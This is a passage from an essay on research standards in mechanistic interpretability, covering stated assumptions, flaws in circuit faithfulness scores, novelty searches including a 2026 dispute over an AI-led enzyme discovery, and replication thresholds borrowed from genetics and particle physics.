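Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them partially. None ran the test the proposal requires of whether its causal claim could fail, though three offered a partial sensitivity check. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two were about flaws in existing methods.

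Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the figures do not show how common the problem is. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But they worked only from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may have been unclear instead.

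The proposal does not depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. A stronger objection, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors might paste in a standard paragraph and change nothing else. The fourth requirement protects best against this, because authors must test an assumption or say what would prove it wrong. The invented team would add little by writing "we assume that the head copies the unrepeated name", but readers could test "this would be wrong if the head favoured John when his name comes first".

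### When the score favours the worse circuit

Some errors come from the score used to search for a circuit. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by overwriting the signals outside it and checking how well the circuit preserves the model's output. This also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit can therefore score well because it works on artificial inputs, even if it is a poor account of how the model normally works.

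Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, or a valid answer in the greater-than task, on 100 held-out prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the held-out prompts.

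To rule out faults in a search method, the researchers made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. When they overwrote signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, the score misranked 6.1% of pairs of altered circuits for the Mary-and-John task and 4.4% for the greater-than task. When they used zeros instead, the figures rose to 19.5% and 53.4%. For circuits from four automatic search methods, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, when they used values from other prompts.

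Some of these mistakes hardly matter, but others are serious. When an altered Mary-and-John circuit scored above the published one in the test that used values from other prompts, it did 0.33 percentage points worse on average, or about one answer in 300. In the greater-than pairs that the test with zeros misranked, the higher-scoring circuit did about 25 points worse.

Geng and colleagues also restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 persistent cases of misranking, which reversed the wrong choice in 96. The altered inputs are therefore probably part of the cause. But they selected these cases, so the 96% does not apply to misranking in general. Their held-out test also overwrites the signals outside the circuit, so the "better" circuit is the one that better reproduces the model's answers under that treatment, which may not be the one the model uses.

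A team choosing between circuits should compare the circuits' answers on held-out prompts instead of relying on the score that guided the search. Those prompts need to differ from the originals in ways that matter to the explanation. If the unrepeated name always comes first, a head that copies the first name will pass as easily as one that copies the unrepeated name.

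## What should be shown before a finding is called new?

The invented team claims that one attention head copies the right name and that nobody has described this head before. Calling a finding new means claiming that it is both true and previously unknown.

Reconstruction, a run on different hardware and an independent review all test whether the finding is true, not whether it is new. Recomputing the 62% would give the same answer even if an earlier paper had already reported it. A reviewer may recognise an earlier result, but only from knowing or searching the literature, not from examining the rows and the code.

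Evidence that a finding is new can also be evidence that it is wrong. A large effect in a model as heavily studied as GPT-2 small is easy to find, so if it is real, somebody has probably seen it already. If nobody has, that is a mild reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replication has raised confidence in the finding to 65%, and that 60% of true findings of this kind have no earlier description. The chance that the finding is both true and new is 0.65 × 0.60, or 39%. Being certain that it was true would raise this to 60%, and being certain that nobody had described it would raise it to 65%. A thorough search for earlier descriptions could therefore help the novelty claim about as much as further experiments.

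### Looking for an earlier description

The team should first write down what the head does without labeling it: at the end of the sentence, it attends to the name that appears only once and raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues called such heads "name movers", so a search for "copying heads" might miss their work.

Searching for the head's number finds only work on the same weights. The search is still worth doing if the team used GPT-2 small, because the head may be one of the three that Wang and colleagues listed.

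Describing the mechanism also requires the team to decide which part of its finding is new. Trott distinguishes between describing one model and drawing conclusions about models in general. His best example of a mechanism that generalises is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, so finding one in a newly released model would add a fact about that model, but the mechanism would not be new.

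The team should also search forums such as LessWrong and shared project pages such as ARBOR, where researchers post partial results on reasoning models. It should keep a copy of anything relevant, because people may delete their posts, as Lan and colleagues warn.

If another group has already looked for such a head and found nothing, the idea is not new and the finding is less certain. Some journals specialise in negative results, but many of these results probably appear only in a forum comment or an appendix.

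The team should also ask people who work on the same question whether they have seen this mechanism, or looked for it without success. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on Anthropic's own team. The field has grown since, but a few well-chosen messages may still reach many of the specialists on a narrow topic.

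If an AI agent proposed the idea, the team has another reason to search the literature, because the agent may be repeating a memorised result without citing the source.

The report should list the places searched, the search terms, the date of the last search, the number of specialists consulted and the closest earlier work. "We found no earlier description" is a statement about the search, and a reader who knows what it covered can extend the search.

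### The enzyme that specialists already knew

A dispute in September 2026 concerned whether a finding about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, was new. Checking the published literature led to a different answer than asking specialists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model had made the discovery "autonomously".

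About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to 20 candidates. An agent noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that Claude then searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions, and that human scientists did the laboratory tests.

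*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, calls the enzymes a novel family. It also makes the interpretability claim that specific internal signals in Anthropic's Mythos 5 model explain how Claude recognised the repeats. Outsiders cannot rerun that analysis without the model's weights.

A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, a reverse transcriptase in one of these viruses and a non-coding region next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The company's narrower claim was that Claude had recognised the repeats and connected them with the enzyme in a single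 system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist whose group at the University of Copenhagen studies these enzymes, disputed the narrower claim as well. Zimmer reports in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022. Mestre said his group had also identified the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before the announcement, but had not published the work. The group had regularly used Anthropic's AI models for three years, and Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, told Zimmer that "many of us know about these systems".

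Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see those conversations. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

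Both sides may be right about who was first, since Anthropic was talking about published work and Mestre about what specialists knew. There is fairly strong evidence that Mestre's group was studying the system earlier. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the research, and Shipman said he had discussed it with Mestre for years. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic used the group's work. The exact prompts and full records of the agents' sessions would help show how much guidance the agents received, but not what was in the model's training data.

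A company that Mestre had advised also filed a patent in 2023 on several reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. A search limited to journals would have missed this filing, whether or not it described the repeats.

"We know of no published description" was more accurate than "novel", and a few messages to specialists before the announcement might have prevented the dispute. A group with unpublished results can also protect itself by depositing a hash of its manuscript with a public archive. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but the group can later use it to prove that the file existed on that date.

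### What publication requires

None of the main outlets for interpretability research requires another team to confirm a result before publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact, and rejects papers without it before review. It expects authors to give others a reasonable way to reproduce the main results, but it does not require them to release their code or say whether anyone has reproduced the results.

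The standard for originality depends on the kind of paper. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to choose a contribution type, one of which is for negative results. It sets a high bar for originality in "Concept & Feasibility" papers, which present highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. The papers with the strongest claims to originality may therefore be among the least confirmed.

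*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It doesn't require novelty, so it can accept a careful replication. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced an official track for reproducibility papers that TMLR has accepted, and TMLR's area chairs can nominate papers for it. Replication is still slow, but this gives researchers a better reason to do it.

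Many small results first appear at mechanistic interpretability workshops held at large conferences. Workshop papers are usually short and get lighter review than main-conference papers. Organisers write a new call for papers each year, so a team with a replication should check the current one.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* have an even lower bar. They contain early findings and minor points that the team does not expect to turn into papers, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". One note in the April 2024 edition proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders. The researchers had tried it briefly in a one-layer transformer, and at first glance the features seemed about as good as those from their usual method. They wrote that they did not consider this "at all dispositive" and suggested that someone else might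 investigate.

The note states its limits clearly, but it has had no outside check. A conference paper has passed review but may describe an equally preliminary result more confidently. Lan and colleagues caution that even a good checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want standards to be one part of a wider discussion of a study's quality.

### Stricter rules in genetics and physics

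Researchers in some fields expect more evidence before announcing a discovery, often because earlier announcements proved unreliable. In the 1990s, geneticists reported hundreds of links between genetic variants and common diseases, many from small samples. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues examined 166 reported links that had each been studied at least three times and found that only six had replicated consistently.

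Geneticists responded in two ways. They adopted a much stricter significance threshold for studies that scan the whole genome. Such a scan amounts to roughly a million independent tests, so the usual 5% threshold becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000}=5\times10^{-8}$$

Journals also came to expect a replication in the same paper. In 2007, a working group convened by two US research institutes set out criteria for a replication. The researchers should use a separate sample that is large enough to detect the effect, drawn from a similar population, and study the same trait. They should find an effect of similar size and in the same direction, at the same variant or at one that people nearly always inherit with it. Another variant in the same gene would not be enough.

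By convention, particle physicists call a result "evidence" at three standard deviations (three sigma) and an "observation" or "discovery" only at five. If no new particle existed, random variation would produce an excess of five sigma or more about once in 3.5 million experiments. The threshold is so strict partly because physicists search a wide range of energies, which makes a chance excess somewhere in that range more likely.

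Particle physicists also value confirmation from a second detector. In July 2012, two teams at CERN announced a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson. The teams used separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and each reported a result of about five sigma. The detectors shared an accelerator, but a fault in one detector would not have affected the other.

A false result can pass a strict statistical threshold or appear in two separate experiments. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The result was about six sigma, but a badly connected fibre-optic cable had distorted the timing. Another detector in the same laboratory found no sign that the neutrinos were faster than light. In 2015, the ATLAS and CMS experiments both saw a modest excess of photon pairs at about the same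 energy. The excess fell short of five sigma and disappeared when they collected more data in 2016.

### What carries over to a cheap experiment

The five-sigma threshold is a poor fit for a small interpretability result, because prompts are cheap. On a bell curve, the spread that Miller and colleagues found between prompts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. An average fall of $m$ percentage points would be five standard errors from zero once the number of prompts reached

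$$n=\left(\frac{5\times37}{m}\right)^2$$

The invented team's 62% effect needs only nine prompts to reach five sigma. A 2% effect would need about 8,600, which a laptop can still run through GPT-2 small. Almost any real difference can therefore reach five sigma, including one caused by a faulty ablation. The main danger, as in the OPERA experiment, is a fault that more data will not remove.

The geneticists' correction for multiple attempts applies better here. If the team tested 144 heads, the corresponding threshold is 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. If it also tried 24 ways of analysing each head, it made 3,456 attempts and the threshold drops to about 0.000014. This is stricter than necessary because the analyses overlap, but the team should at least report how many combinations it tried. Measuring the chosen head again on held-out prompts is simpler than correcting the threshold.

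Asking for a second sample is also reasonable, because an interpretability researcher can write new sentences in an afternoon, while geneticists may have to recruit thousands of people and particle physicists may have to build a detector. Under the working group's conditions, a replication would need to test the same head in the same model with the same kind of ablation, use enough prompts, and find a drop of similar size. Finding that another head in the same layer also matters would not replicate the claim.

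The nearest equivalent of a second detector is a second implementation of the ablation, written by someone who has not seen the first. Like ATLAS and CMS, the two implementations would not be fully independent, because they would share the model's weights. This doesn't weaken a claim about one model, since the claim is about those weights. The team needs to test other models only if it makes a claim about them.

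A reasonable minimum for calling a small result new would be a replication with new prompts and independently written code, a suitable null baseline, and a documented search for earlier work. No venue has adopted this standard.

### Matching the words to the evidence

Unlike particle physicists, interpretability researchers have not agreed on separate words for weaker and stronger evidence, so one team may say "discovered" where another says "briefly investigated". The table below combines the distinctions drawn so far. It is not an existing standard, and its figures are invented.

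| Evidence | Wording it justifies | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Observed once | "On 300 prompts, replacing this head's output with an average lowered the logit difference by 62%" | "This head is responsible for 62% of the behaviour" |
| Recomputed | "Someone outside the team calculated the same 62% from our saved rows" | "An outside researcher confirmed the effect" |
| Reproduced | "Running our code on another type of GPU gave 61.8%" | "The effect is robust" |
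| Reviewed | "A reviewer with no stake in the result examined the prompts, rows and code, and we have published her report" | "An expert verified the mechanism" |
| Replicated | "With new prompts and its own code, a second team measured a fall of 58% in the same model" | "Language models use a head like this" |
| New | "Another team has replicated the effect, and we found no earlier description in the sources listed, which we last searched on 5 October 2026" | "We are the first to discover this mechanism" |

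A result can go through the rows in any order. A reviewer may examine a result before anyone reruns it, and a team can report a search for earlier work at any stage. But calling a finding new also implies that it is true, so the claim needs a replication to support it.

The claim should also name the models. Trott gives templates for general claims, including one for claiming that heads with a certain function appear in each of a listed set of models. "We found such heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M" is easier to check than "language models contain such heads", and a later team can extend the list.

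If a later check fails, the wording has to change again. Suppose the second team gets 15% instead of 58%. The report can still include the original team's 62%, but it should also give the 15% and stop calling the finding new until somebody explains the difference.

### Would strict standards slow small teams?

A student working alone may have no colleague who can write a second implementation, while a large laboratory can assign someone to do it. If venues required outside confirmation before publication, they would probably favour large laboratories. The requirement might also discourage the quick, informal exchange that has helped the field grow. Lan and colleagues, who want more auditing, agree that a new field benefits from being free and flexible at first, but they argue that mechanistic interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting minimum standards.

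A strict rule would also hold back some correct results. In the earlier invented example, half of all results were right, and 20% of the right ones failed a replication. A venue that rejected every result that failed a replication would turn away one correct result for every ten submissions.

On the other hand, false leads cost other people time. Suppose that a replication takes 20 hours and that three teams would each spend 40 hours building on the result. In the same example, half of the results were wrong and a replication caught 56% of those. On average, it would save

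$$0.5\times0.56\times(3\times40)\approx34\text{ hours}$$

which is more than it costs. If only one team would build on the result, the saving would be about 11 hours and the replication would not pay for itself. These figures ignore the harm from rejecting correct results, but they suggest that a check is most worthwhile when other people are about to rely on the finding.

Work on a false lead can still be useful. In a note in *Circuits Updates*, Tom Henighan of Anthropic gives the example of caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a weightless fluid. Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to work out principles that engineers still apply to heat engines. The example is a good reason to publish imperfect explanations, but a weaker one to publish careless measurements, because a percentage measured on the wrong attention head gives later researchers little to build on.

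The best compromise is to publish results early but apply a strict standard before calling them new. The invented team could post its 62% result immediately, with the rows, the code and a statement that nobody else has checked it. That would give the finding a public date, which Mestre's group lacked, and let others test the claim while the team searches for earlier work.

Modest wording will not stop everyone from building on a result before it is confirmed. The ATLAS and CMS teams never called their 2015 excess a discovery, but theorists still wrote hundreds of papers about it before it disappeared. Those theorists could see how weak the evidence was. Readers of a small interpretability result can judge this only if the team reports which checks it has done and how many analyses it tried.
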